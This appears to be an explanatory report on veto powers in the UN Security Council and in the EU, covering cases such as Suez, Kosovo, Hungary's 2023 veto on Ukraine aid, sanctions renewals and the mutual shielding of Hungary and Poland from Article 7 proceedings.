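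In 1956, the veto protected Britain, France and the Soviet Union from Security Council action, but Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire within about a week and had left Egypt by Christmas. The United States had refused to help Britain support the falling pound until British troops withdrew. The Soviet army stayed in Hungary because no state was willing to risk war to remove it.

Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had the same veto, so the different results came from the balance of power outside the Council. The draft resolution on Hungary that the Soviet Union vetoed did not propose war, and the United States had already decided against military intervention, so the veto did not prevent a war.

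### Kosovo, Iraq and the option of acting alone

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks to stop its forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. NATO did not ask the Council to authorise force because it expected a Russian veto and possibly a Chinese one. When Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing, only three Council members voted for it. Russia then helped negotiate a settlement, which the Council endorsed in June with China abstaining.

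Iraq in 2003 followed a similar course at first. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a resolution clearing the way for an invasion, but France said it would vote against one. The sponsors also lacked a reliable nine votes, so their draft might have failed without a veto. They withdrew it, and the invasion began within days. That May the Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers but did not approve the invasion.

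The expected vetoes denied the attackers of Yugoslavia and Iraq the Council's approval but did not stop them from attacking. Neither war led to fighting between great powers. Russia could oppose both wars without having to defend either country, whatever the Council decided. A defender of the veto could argue that Russia might have responded more strongly if the Council had formally overruled it, but there is no direct evidence for this.

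In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), the political scientist Erik Voeten argues that this ability to act alone affects bargaining inside the Council. If the United States can credibly threaten to act without the Council, the other permanent members must compare a proposed resolution with what the United States would do alone, not just with no action.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, possible responses to a crisis run from 0 (no action) to 10 (a full invasion). Russia prefers 2 and the United States prefers 8. Each government dislikes an outcome more the further it is from its preference.

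If the United States cannot act alone, the default outcome is 0, which is two steps from Russia's preference. Russia will accept any resolution up to 4, because 4 is also two steps away, and will veto anything stronger.

Now suppose that the United States can carry out an operation at level 7 by itself, but that acting alone has drawbacks equivalent to one extra step from its preference. Without a resolution, the outcome is now 7, five steps from Russia's preference, so Russia will accept any resolution up to 7. The United States loses two steps by acting alone, one because level 7 is a step from its preference and one because of the drawbacks, so it will accept any resolution at 6 or above. The two sides can therefore agree on something between 6 and 7. Russia still has its veto, but it now accepts a resolution that it would have blocked before.

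The permanent members may cast few vetoes even when they disagree. Vetoes blocked ten proposals in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade, and Security Council Report links this to American dominance as well as better relations. Some resolutions may have passed because Russia and China expected the United States to act anyway and wanted some influence over how it did so.

The argument also needs an explanation of why bargaining failed over Kosovo and Iraq. The other members may have doubted that the threat was serious, or thought that approving the action would damage them more than letting it happen without them. Leaders sometimes gain support at home by opposing a war they cannot stop. The simple example leaves out these benefits of voting no.

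### What comparisons can show

In *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (2012), Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt compared the UN's responses to international crises from 1945 to 2002. They found that the severity of a crisis explained the level of UN involvement better than the permanent members' interests did, although those interests also mattered. This counts against the view that the UN acts only where it suits the great powers. The study does not measure the effect of the veto, because the same five states had one throughout the period.

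The Council's use of sanctions allows a rough comparison between the Cold War and later years. The Council created only two sanctions regimes from 1946 to 1989, against Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, and has created more than two dozen since. The veto stayed the same, so something else must explain the increase, most obviously better relations between the permanent members after the Cold War. The veto obstructs the Council most when those relations are bad, which is also when its defenders consider it most necessary.

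The UN has always had the veto, so no study can compare these events with what would have happened without it. Since 1945, no two governments that both held permanent seats at the time have fought an open war against each other. The veto may have contributed to that, but those governments also had nuclear weapons for most of the period and other strong reasons to avoid a direct war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union argued publicly in the Council, but their leaders settled the dispute in direct messages.

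Defenders therefore cannot treat the long peace between great powers as proof that the veto works. Their best evidence is more limited. Japan left the League after losing a vote, while no permanent member has left the UN. Critics likewise cannot blame the veto for every death in a war that the Council failed to stop, because without a veto governments might have ignored the resolutions, refused to supply troops or left the organisation. The critics' case is stronger where a veto ended something useful that the Council was already doing, as with the aid crossings into Syria, where convoys were already running and the vetoed drafts would not have required any great power to fight.

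## Where does the EU still require unanimity, and what has that blocked?

The Council of the European Union decides most legislation by qualified majority. To block a proposal, a government needs the support of either twelve other states or at least three others that, together with it, contain more than 35% of the EU's population. The subjects below require unanimity, so a single government can veto a proposal.

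| Subject | Decisions that one government can block |
|---|---|
| Foreign and security policy | Imposing or renewing sanctions, sending a military mission |
| Enlargement | Admitting a country, and each stage of the talks before that |
| Taxation | Common rules on VAT, fuel duties or corporate tax |
| EU finances | The long-term budget and the sources of the EU's revenue |
| Justice, policing and social protection | Common rules on family law, operational police cooperation, social security |
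| Citizenship | New rights for EU citizens |
| Treaty change | Any ordinary revision, which every state must also ratify |

The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* lists most of these subjects. It also includes a less familiar case, in which ministers must be unanimous to change a Commission proposal without the Commission's agreement. One government can therefore block amendments that the Commission opposes, even if it could not block the law itself.

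Ministers usually look for agreement even where they could vote. *A year of Council votes* (von Ondarza, 2026) counted 97 public votes between July 2025 and July 2026. Every government voted in favour in 52 of them, some abstained but none voted against in 19, and at least one voted against in 26. In some earlier years, no government voted against in about 90% of votes. The Council normally votes only once negotiators have reached broad agreement, so these figures do not cover proposals that never got that far.

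### How a veto becomes a bargaining tool

A government can veto a decision it cares little about to win concessions on something that matters more to it. In September 2020 Cyprus held up sanctions on Belarusian officials who had helped to rig an election and beat protesters. It had no objection to the sanctions themselves but wanted the EU to act against Turkey, which was drilling for gas in waters that Cyprus claims. Cyprus lifted its veto in early October, after EU leaders had warned Turkey that sanctions could follow.

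This tactic works best when the other governments need a decision soon and have no other way to get it. The treaties do not forbid it. Euronews (2026) points out that no formal safeguard separates a veto that defends sovereignty from one used as leverage on an unrelated subject. Governments also have good reason to deny any link. *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) quotes Patrick Müller, a professor of European studies, who says Hungary tried to "veil" the connection so that its objections appeared to be about foreign policy.

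### The €50 billion for Ukraine

In June 2023 the Commission proposed €50 billion in loans and grants for Ukraine from 2024 to 2027. The plan required changing the EU's long-term budget, which needs unanimity. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, objected to committing so much money for so long and wanted any aid to come from outside the EU budget.

The EU was also withholding about €30 billion from Hungary, largely over rule-of-law concerns. Shortly before the leaders' summit in December, one of Orbán's closest advisers indicated that Hungary could accept the Ukraine money if the EU released all of these funds. On 13 December, the day before the summit, the Commission unblocked €10.2 billion. It said Hungary had carried out the judicial reforms it had asked for. Critics in the European Parliament called the decision a concession to blackmail.

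EU leaders had to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine and whether to give it €50 billion in aid. Orbán left the room by arrangement for the first decision, and the other 26 leaders agreed to open talks. That night he vetoed the aid. The next morning he said on Hungarian radio that the dispute was an opportunity for Hungary to get all of its withheld EU money, not just part of it.

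In January Orbán offered a compromise. The EU could pay the money in yearly instalments if all 27 governments approved each one, which would have given Hungary a new veto every year. The other governments refused. They were preparing to raise the money among themselves if necessary, although this would have been slower and more complicated. The *Financial Times* also published details of an EU document describing how cutting off Hungary's funds could frighten investors and weaken its currency. EU officials said it was a background note, not a plan.

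On 1 February 2024 Orbán met the leaders of France, Germany, Italy and the EU institutions before a special summit, and all 27 governments approved the full €50 billion for Ukraine soon after the summit began. Hungary got a yearly debate on how the money was being spent, a possible review after two years and a reminder that the EU should apply its budget rules fairly. It did not get a yearly veto or the rest of its withheld funds.

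The veto delayed the agreement by seven weeks and changed little in it. If Hungary gained anything substantial, it was the €10.2 billion it received before casting the veto. Nobody outside the Commission can be sure whether the threat of a veto affected the decision to release that money. Hungary's position was weak because the other members could act without it, which is also why Russia's position was weak in Voeten's model of the Security Council. Once the other members had a workable alternative, Hungary would have lost their goodwill by continuing the veto and would not have stopped the aid.

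### Ukraine and Russia in 2025 and 2026

Hungary continued to block EU decisions in early 2025, when it prevented the next step in Ukraine's membership talks, obstructed the renewal of sanctions on Russia and held up payments from the European Peace Facility, which funds military aid, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre.

In the summer of 2025, Slovakia held up the EU's eighteenth package of sanctions on Russia for several weeks, mainly because it objected to a separate plan to end imports of Russian gas. The Council could pass the gas plan by qualified majority, so Slovakia used its veto over sanctions instead. It let the package through in July, after the Commission gave it written assurances about gas supplies and prices.

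In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to raise €90 billion for Ukraine through joint borrowing that left out Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, according to The Public's *EU seeks to circumvent national vetoes*. Hungary was still able to block the loan at a summit in March 2026 because the plan depended on another unanimous change to the long-term budget. In February, Hungary had threatened to block new sanctions over a dispute about the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil across Ukraine.

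Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as prime minister that spring. In June his government dropped Hungary's veto on the first of six "clusters" of subjects in Ukraine's membership talks, after securing recognition of its concerns about the rights of ethnic Hungarians in Ukraine (Jarábik, *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?*, 2026). In September it blocked the talks again until Ukraine passed laws on those rights (Euronews, *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process*, 2026). Two more clusters opened in October after the countries reached an agreement (Euronews, *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto*, 2026). In November Euronews (2026) reported that Hungary would give up its veto on the remaining questions.

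The new government therefore kept using the veto, but to press a demand closely connected to the decision it was blocking, since the treatment of minorities is a normal part of any membership negotiation. Ukraine could meet this demand by changing its own laws, whereas it had no control over the money the EU was withholding from Orbán.

Other governments also made demands. In the summer of 2026 Greece, which has one of the world's largest merchant fleets, delayed the twenty-first sanctions package because it would have banned ships from carrying Russian liquefied gas to countries outside the EU. The final text exempted some shipments under contracts signed before the war, according to *Elkezdett ragadni az orbáni példa* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava that draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*.

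In September all 27 governments had to agree to renew the EU's list of more than 3,000 people and organisations under sanctions over the war, or the whole list would lapse. Slovakia wanted to remove Alisher Usmanov, a Russian-Uzbek metals billionaire. Zoria (2026) reported in *EU sanctions rollover stalls over Russian oligarch Usmanov* that France supported the demand. Luxembourg then asked to remove another billionaire, Mikhail Fridman, who was claiming $16 billion from the country over his frozen assets.

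France cited national security. The day after the EU removed Usmanov, Azerbaijan's president pardoned Martin Ryan, a French citizen serving ten years for espionage. Meduza's *‘A triumph of money, filth, and hypocrisy’* (2026) describes the pardon as what France received in an exchange, but France has not confirmed this.

Latvia was the last government to resist the deal, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Removes Billionaires Usmanov and Fridman From Sanctions List* (2026). Latvia had the same veto as France, but using it would have ended the sanctions on everyone else on the list, which Latvia wanted to keep. France could more credibly risk letting the sanctions expire. When a measure is about to expire, the governments that most want to keep it gain the least bargaining power from a veto.

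The settlement also renewed the list until 22 September 2029, whereas earlier renewals had lasted six months. A spokesperson for the Irish presidency of the Council, quoted in The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026), called the result a "difficult compromise". Until September 2029, no government can threaten to let the list lapse, and removing a name early requires every government's agreement. Latvia, whose veto had put the sanctions at risk, can now use it to block early removals.

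### Tax and enlargement

In 2021 more than 130 countries, including every EU member except Cyprus, agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. Applying this across the EU required a directive, which the Council had to approve unanimously. Poland blocked the directive in April 2022. It wanted a guarantee that the other half of the international agreement, on where the largest companies pay tax, would also take effect. It lifted its veto in June, two weeks after the Commission approved Poland's plan for spending EU recovery money.

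Hungary vetoed the directive on the same day, although it had supported an earlier version. It argued that the tax would harm European companies during an energy crisis. In December it accepted the directive as part of a deal that also covered aid to Ukraine and Hungary's EU funds. Two governments had delayed the law by about eight months, but it still took effect as planned at the start of 2024.

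Governments sometimes veto a tax proposal simply because they object to the tax itself. In 2018 the Commission proposed a 3% tax on the revenues of large digital companies. Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland opposed it, and the plan, which needed unanimity, failed in March 2019. Ireland had an obvious interest in blocking the tax because it hosts the European headquarters of several of these companies. France introduced its own 3% tax that July.

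An applicant can face vetoes from several member states in turn, as North Macedonia did. It became a candidate in 2005 under the name Macedonia. Greece, which has a region of the same name, blocked membership talks for about a decade. The country changed its name in 2019 to settle the dispute, but France blocked the talks that October because it wanted to reform how the EU admits new members. The EU then changed the procedure and approved the talks, but Bulgaria stopped them in November 2020 over its shared history with North Macedonia and the status of the Macedonian language.

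Bulgaria lifted its veto on North Macedonia's EU accession talks in 2022 under a French compromise. The talks formally began that July, but North Macedonia had to recognise Bulgarians in its constitution before they could move beyond an initial stage. The government elected in 2024 refused to do this without assurances that Bulgaria would make no further demands. Its caution is understandable, since the country had already changed its name to remove one veto and then faced two more.

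The unanimity rule protects Bulgaria from domination by larger members, but it also gives Bulgaria considerable power over a smaller neighbour that wants to join, because an applicant has no vote.

### Counts of vetoes and studies of delay

The political scientist Michal Ovádek keeps the most detailed list of EU vetoes on *euverse*, a website that tracks EU data. He compiles it by hand from public records going back to 2010. By March 2026 he had counted 48 vetoes, according to Heinz and Batista Cabanas. Hungary was responsible for 21, or 44%, and Poland for seven. Greece, the Netherlands and Austria had two each, and several other states had at least one.

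Daily News Hungary's *Hungary's EU vetoes* cites a different count: 30 foreign-policy vetoes between 2016 and 2022, 60% of them Hungarian. That would be 18 Hungarian vetoes in seven years on one subject, leaving only three of Ovádek's 21 for all other subjects and years, so the two counts must define a veto differently. Both leave out private threats, as the Security Council tallies do, and both count a delay of a few weeks the same as one that lasts for years.

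Researchers have also measured the effect of unanimity by how long decisions take. In *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (2000), Heiner Schulz and Thomas König studied several thousand Commission proposals from the 1980s and 1990s using event-history analysis, which estimates how likely a pending proposal is to pass at any given time. Proposals that needed only a qualified majority passed faster than those that needed unanimity, while giving the European Parliament a larger role slowed decisions.

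This comparison probably overstates the effect of the rule. Governments kept unanimity for the subjects they found most sensitive, and those would have taken longer under any rule. The study also covers only legislation. Evidence on delays to sanctions and other foreign-policy decisions comes mainly from individual cases. EPRS's *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy* (2023), a study for the European Parliament, concludes that the unanimity requirement has obstructed EU action on human rights, sanctions, and military and civilian missions.

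### The case for keeping unanimity

Eleven governments called for an end to "obstructive" foreign-policy vetoes in September 2026, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). Many smaller states have been reluctant to go that far. Germany has about 19% of the EU's population and Malta about 0.1%, so Malta's vote rarely affects the result under qualified majority voting, whereas unanimity gives Malta the same power to block a decision as Germany. Orbán's government made this argument for years, calling unanimity one of the last guarantees of small countries' sovereignty, and its own use of the veto does not make the argument wrong.

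Supporters also say that unanimity makes decisions more legitimate at home, because voters can remove their own government but not the governments that outvoted it. This matters most for war and taxation, where national parliaments have traditionally had the final say. Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in a 2008 referendum. They approved it in 2009, after the other governments promised that it would not affect Ireland's military neutrality or give the EU new powers over Irish taxes.

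A majority may also need outvoted governments to carry out the policy it adopts, and there is some evidence that they do not always comply. In September 2015 the Council decided by qualified majority to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary took none and the Czech Republic took only twelve. Poland had voted in favour but refused to take part after a change of government. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice found that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law, but by then the scheme had expired.

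This argument applies less well to sanctions on individuals. Banks and border officials in every member state would have to enforce them, but the burden on a government that had voted against them would usually be small. The argument is stronger for a decision such as the ban on gas shipments, which would have badly hurt Greek shipowners.

Small states can do well when the Council votes. In von Ondarza's figures, Cyprus, Ireland, Lithuania and Luxembourg supported every decision in the thirteen months he studied, while Germany voted against or abstained seven times. He attributes this to the small states' skill in negotiation. They may also have had more influence because other governments knew they would need the small states' votes on subjects that require unanimity.

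## How did Hungary and Poland shield each other from Article 7?

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU's main procedure against a member that breaches its values, also requires unanimity. Those values include democracy, the rule of law and respect for human rights. If a breach is serious and persistent, the other members can suspend some of the state's rights, including its government's vote in the Council. The Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures* describes the procedure as a last resort.

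The European Commission opened a case against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened one against Hungary in September 2018. Neither country lost any rights under Article 7. The usual explanation is mutual shielding, in which two members each promise to veto sanctions against the other.

### The three votes

Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* provides for three decisions. Under Article 7(1), the Council may determine by a four-fifths majority that there is "a clear risk of a serious breach" by a member state, and may send the state recommendations. This works as a formal warning. Under Article 7(2), the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, may unanimously determine that a serious and persistent breach exists. Under Article 7(3), the Council may then suspend some of the state's rights by qualified majority.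 The state stays in the EU and must still obey EU law.

Under Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the accused state does not vote or count towards the totals, which leaves 26 of the Union's 27 states.

| Decision | Who can propose it | Votes needed from the other 26 states | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1): a serious breach is at risk | Nine states, the Commission or the Parliament | 21 | Same as a vote against |
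| 7(2): a serious and persistent breach exists | Nine states or the Commission | No vote against | Does not block |
| 7(3): suspension of rights | The treaty names no proposer | 19, with 65% of the 26 states' population | Same as a vote against |

The suspension vote requires 72% of the states instead of the usual 55%, according to ECNL (2025), a centre for non-profit law. The Parliament must also consent to a finding under Article 7(1) or 7(2), by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. It can start the procedure by proposing a warning, as it did with Hungary, but it cannot propose the finding that leads to sanctions.

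Verfassungsblog's *A Legal Scalpel Instead of an Axe* notes that the leaders can vote on whether a breach exists without a prior warning from the Council, but that the Council cannot suspend any rights until the leaders have found a breach. The article suggests suspending only selected rights, which might make the unanimous vote politically easier.

### Why two accused states are safer than one

If only Poland faces a case, its leader has no vote on it, so Poland needs at least one of the other 26 leaders to vote against finding a breach. A friendly government might do this, but it would have to defend an accused state in public and might get little in return.

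If Hungary also faces a case, it has a strong reason to help Poland. Article 354 excludes only "the Member State in question" from voting, so each country can vote to protect the other. The consensus-minus-one rule in the OSCE, a security organisation, has the same gap.

The other governments cannot avoid a veto by dealing with one country first. To stop Hungary from voting on Poland, they would have to suspend Hungary's voting rights, which requires a unanimous finding that Poland can veto. If they start with Poland, Hungary can veto the finding.

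The Hungarian and Polish governments did not need a written agreement, because either could expect to lose its own protection if it broke its promise to protect the other. But the arrangement could last only as long as both governments stayed in office.

### From Orbán's pledge to December 2026

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won power in Hungary in 2010. It used its two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution and weaken the independence of the courts. In Poland, the Law and Justice party won the 2015 election. Its government refused to publish rulings of the Constitutional Tribunal that went against it.

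On 8 January 2016, before there was any case to block, Orbán announced that Hungary would veto Article 7 sanctions against Poland. The Commission was not due to discuss the Polish changes until 13 January, according to *Kim Scheppele in Politico* (2016).

The Commission spent almost two years in talks with the Polish government before opening its case on 20 December 2017. Its complaint concerned the courts, including the Supreme Court and the body that chooses judges. Within hours, Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, signed two of the laws the Commission had objected to. Majalla's *Europe's Authoritarian Equilibrium* attributes this to his confidence that Hungary would veto any sanctions.

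The Parliament opened its case against Hungary on 12 September 2018, with 448 votes in favour, 197 against and 48 abstentions. Its complaint was much broader than the Commission's and covered twelve subjects, from judicial independence and corruption to academic freedom and the treatment of migrants. The Polish foreign ministry promptly said Poland would vote against any sanctions on Hungary.

Poland also supported Hungary before the Court of Justice of the EU in *Hungary v Parliament*. Hungary argued that the Parliament should have counted abstentions as votes cast. Counting them would have reduced the majority from 69% to 65%, just below the two-thirds required. The Court rejected the argument in June 2021.

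Ministers held six hearings on each country between June 2018 and May 2023, according to Coman and Thinus (2024), whose *Article 7 TEU on the Agenda of the Council’s Rotating Presidency* draws on twelve interviews with diplomats and officials. At a first hearing, the accused government could speak for up to an hour. Each of the other governments could then ask two questions of up to two minutes each on every issue, and the accused government had up to ten minutes to answer each question. It also made the closing remarks, with no time limit. Diplomats complained that, apart from asking follow-up questions, they could not react to what they heard.

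Some governments that chaired the Council avoided the subject. Neither Austria nor Romania held a hearing on Hungary during its six months in the chair, so the first hearing took place a year after the Parliament's vote. The Council never voted on a warning to Hungary or Poland. Jankovsky, writing for the Czech think tank Europeum, observes that it had no deadline for doing so.

Law and Justice lost its majority in the October 2023 election, and Donald Tusk became Poland's prime minister that December. The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024 because it no longer saw a clear risk of a serious breach, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Belgian EU Presidency Urges Member States to Advance Article 7 Procedure*. Tusk's government had promised to restore the courts' independence, but it had not yet repealed the main disputed laws, and President Duda could veto its bills.

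By then Poland no longer protected Hungary, but Slovakia had taken its place. In January 2024 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would never agree to take away Hungary's voting rights. The Council held further hearings on Hungary in June 2024 and May 2025, again without a vote.

After Péter Magyar replaced Orbán in 2026, Magyar's government began to change some of the disputed laws, according to the Croatian news report *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* (tportal, 2026). In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end Article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament planned to visit Hungary in October and expected to make a final decision in early 2027.

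The Council's agenda for 13 October included an update on the case, according to the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council* (2026). Its agenda for 19 November also listed Hungary, along with Cyprus, Lithuania and Luxembourg, for the ministers' annual rule-of-law dialogue. Unlike an Article 7 hearing, that dialogue does not imply that a country is at risk of breaching the Union's values.

Opinion was divided on whether Hungary had done enough. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) Group, to which Magyar's party belongs, argued in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer breached EU values. In the HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values* (2026), seven Hungarian civil society organisations welcomed important reforms but called them far from comprehensive and noted that some promised changes had not yet happened.

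The case was still open in early December 2026. The Parliament was due to vote on it that month, and Fidesz's group planned a motion demanding an immediate and unconditional end to the procedure, according to Gondola's *A Patrióták a Magyarországgal szembeni 7-es cikk szerinti eljárás azonnali lezárását követelik* (2026). Socialist members wanted further democratic reforms first. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that the question had become caught up in talks about the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle.

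Article 7 contains no procedure for closing a case that has never reached a vote. The Commission withdrew its own proposal against Poland, so the Parliament would presumably have to withdraw the one against Hungary.

### Did the shield stop the Council from voting?

By shielding each other, Hungary and Poland made it practically impossible to suspend either country's rights, because suspension requires a unanimous finding under Article 7(2). But a warning under Article 7(1) needed only 21 votes, or 22 before the United Kingdom left the EU. In both periods, at least six governments had to withhold their support to defeat a warning, and Hungary and Poland could each provide only one of those six for the other.

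The expected veto may still have discouraged other governments from holding the first vote, since a warning would have annoyed the accused country and could not have led to sanctions. The veto also made a warning less frightening, as Duda's signature on the two laws suggests. But even without sanctions, a warning would have put a four-fifths majority of governments on record as believing that a member was at serious risk of breaching the Union's values, and it would have let the Council send recommendations.

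The Council was equally inactive before the shield existed. From 2010 to 2015, Fidesz governed Hungary while a centrist, pro-EU party led Poland's government. The Parliament warned in 2013 that Hungary risked breaching EU values, but the Council did not act. The Council also held no vote on Hungary in the two years after Tusk took office in Poland. Slovakia's promise still protected Hungary from sanctions in those years, but Slovakia alone could not have blocked a warning.

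Diplomats also told Coman and Thinus that the Council had never attempted a vote because there was no four-fifths majority. German diplomats feared that going further would disrupt all the Council's work. Governments negotiate many subjects at the same time, so a minister who antagonised Hungary over its courts might soon need its support on something else. One interviewee said every government asks itself whether the procedure could one day affect its own country.

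Fidesz also had allies in the EPP, to which it belonged until 2021, and the Majalla article argues that they protected it. The Commission never opened an Article 7 case against Hungary. In September 2017 its vice-president Frans Timmermans said the situation there was not comparable to Poland's. Verfassungsblog's *Why Poland and not Hungary?* (2018) disputes this, citing studies that had documented years of attacks on the rule of law in Hungary.

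Pech (2025), in *Contribution on the future of the rule of law in the EU*, traces the reluctance to use Article 7 to 2000, when fourteen governments cut back diplomatic contacts with Austria after a far-right party joined its ruling coalition. They lifted the measures within the year, and many politicians concluded that such interventions backfire. Pech calls this a myth and says it turned calls for "dialogue" into a way to disguise inaction.

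Governments became more willing to criticise Hungary. Měšťánková (2025), in *Council and the Protection of the Rule of Law in the EU*, found that Central and Eastern European states gradually became more active in the Council's discussions. She identifies states' responses to Russia's invasion of Ukraine as one of the main influences on their behaviour, along with party ideology, the quality of their own democracy and length of EU membership.

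In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches. European Movement Ireland's *Article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU* describes how the law increased pressure on the Council to vote. That May, 20 governments signed a Dutch declaration condemning Hungary's new measures against LGBT+ people, according to European Pravda's *Will Hungary lose its EU veto power and which countries oppose it* (2025). Bulgaria, Croatia, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia did not sign.

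The 20 signatories were one short of the number needed for a warning. Some of them might have refused to vote for one, since signing a declaration is easier. But European Pravda thought that Poland and Romania might eventually support sanctions. Poland was days away from a presidential election, and its government probably wanted to keep the subject out of the campaign. The Council may therefore have been close to the required majority, but it did not hold a vote before Orbán lost power a year later.

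Hungary and Poland's protection of each other therefore explains well why neither was sanctioned, but it does little to explain why neither received a warning. At that first step, other governments' reluctance mattered more.

Some of that reluctance was reasonable, because if a majority could remove a government's vote for how it used its veto, the veto would no longer protect that government from domination. Belgium pressed the other governments to advance the Hungarian case in 2024, partly because Hungary resisted sanctions on Russia and Ukraine's membership. Hungarian Conservative therefore described Article 7 as an instrument of pressure on Hungary's foreign policy. But that doesn't explain how the case began, since the Parliament's 2018 complaint was about conditions inside Hungary and came more than three years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

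### The proposal to join the two cases

In October 2016, before either case had begun, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele urged the Commission to start the procedure against both countries to stop them from shielding each other. Her proposal appeared in Verfassungsblog's *Can Poland be Sanctioned by the EU?* Hungary and Poland could each vote against a warning to the other, but neither could block it alone. Once the Council had warned both, she argued, neither should have a vote on sanctions against the other. Otherwise, a state that had been warned could let another go unpunished for the same thing.

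Scheppele was less clear about when a state would lose its vote. In one passage she referred to states with sanctions pending against them, and in another to states that the Council had already warned. This difference mattered in September 2018, when cases were pending against both Hungary and Poland but the Council had warned neither.

If a pending case were enough to remove a country's vote on Article 7 sanctions against another, the other governments could have ignored the Hungarian and Polish vetoes from that month on. But that reading would be open to serious abuse, because nine governments could take away an opponent's vote by filing a proposal against that country. Requiring a warning first would be a better safeguard, but the Council would then have needed a four-fifths majority against each country, and it never voted on either.

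Painot's *The use of Article 7 as a protection tool* reaches a similar result from the principle of *effet utile*, which holds that when a legal text is in doubt, courts should choose the interpretation that gives it effect. Painot argues that neither accused state's vote should count in the other's case, because mutual shielding would make the sanctions procedure useless.

The main objection is that the treaty's text leaves little room for doubt. Scheppele had written that the treaty did not expressly stop an accused state from voting on its own case, and that everyone had merely assumed it could not vote. If so, other states could have extended that unwritten rule to a second accused state. In a comment below her article, Manuel Müller pointed out that Article 354 expressly bars the state in question from voting, and that it mentions no other state. He agreed that her proposal suited the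 purpose of Article 7 but thought it hard to base on the wording.

The constitutional lawyer Gábor Halmai also concluded that neither article supported the exclusion. Filip Czerwiński wrote in 2018 that the drafters of Article 7 had not anticipated two offenders at once. He saw no solution except a treaty change, which Hungary and Poland would both have had to ratify.

The other governments never tried the plan, so no court has ruled on it. If they had sanctioned Poland without counting Hungary's vote, Poland could have challenged the decision. The Court of Justice has limited powers to review Article 7 decisions, but it can check whether the institutions followed the correct procedure.

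The plan would also have worked only if the two states protecting each other both faced Article 7 cases. Slovakia faced none when it promised to protect Hungary in 2024, so it would have kept its vote.

In Verfassungsblog (2025), legal scholars proposed a different way to discount Hungary's vote, this time on sanctions against Russia. If Hungary vetoed renewing the sanctions and all the other governments agreed that the veto violated EU values, the chair would record it as an abstention. Critics objected that this would disregard treaty procedures. The scholars replied that it would apply only to a systematic pattern of obstruction that threatened peace, the Union's values and people's well-being.

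### Withholding money by qualified majority

The EU could put pressure on Hungary and Poland without a unanimous vote by withholding money. In December 2020 it adopted the conditionality regulation (Regulation 2020/2092), which lets the Council withhold EU funds from a state whose breaches of the rule of law harm the EU's budget or seriously risk doing so. The Commission proposes each measure and the Council decides by qualified majority, so neither Hungary nor Poland could veto a measure against the other.

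The regulation also needed only a qualified majority, so the two governments could not veto it. In November 2020 they instead vetoed the EU's long-term budget and the borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund, a package worth about €1.8 trillion. The other governments began to discuss setting up the recovery fund without them. Hungary and Poland also stood to lose a lot of money if the package failed.

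Hungary and Poland lifted their vetoes in December 2020 in return for a delay. The regulation's text did not change, but the Commission promised not to use it until the Court of Justice had ruled on whether it was legal (Höpner 2021, *Der Konflikt um die Rechtsstaatlichkeit in Polen*). The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the two countries filed their lawsuits that March.

Hungary and Poland argued that the regulation lacked a legal basis and upset the balance Article 7 had established between EU institutions, according to *Case C-156/21 Hung. v. Eur. Parl. & Council*. In effect, they claimed that a qualified majority was imposing a punishment for which the treaty required unanimity. The Court rejected both challenges on 16 February 2022. It reasoned that Article 7 covers breaches of all the Union's values, whereas the regulation only protects the budget from certain breaches of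 the rule of law.

The Commission began to use the regulation against Hungary on 27 April 2022, after Orbán had won another election on 3 April. The vetoes of 2020 had therefore kept the regulation unused for almost sixteen months.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed withholding €7.5 billion from Hungary because of corruption and flaws in public contracts. In December the Council reduced this to €6.3 billion as part of a deal in which Hungary lifted its vetoes on aid to Ukraine and the minimum corporate tax. Hungary could not block the sanction, but these vetoes may have helped reduce it.

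Most of the money was frozen under other rules. That same month the Commission held back almost all of Hungary's €22 billion in regional development funds, which included the €6.3 billion, because recipients must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Hungary also could not receive €5.8 billion in recovery grants until it completed 27 reforms, known as "super milestones".

### The €10 billion released in December 2023

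The €10.2 billion that the Commission unblocked on the eve of the Ukraine summit came from the regional funds. Hungary could now claim this sum as reimbursement for money it spent on approved projects. The other governments had no vote on the release, since the Commission alone judged whether Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence.

There was a legal case for releasing the money. In May 2023 Hungary had passed a law that gave more power to the National Judicial Council, a body of judges elected by other judges. If that law met the conditions, the Commission could not withhold the money because of Hungary's behaviour on other subjects. The Commission still withheld the €6.3 billion, because Hungary had not dealt with the problems behind that decision.

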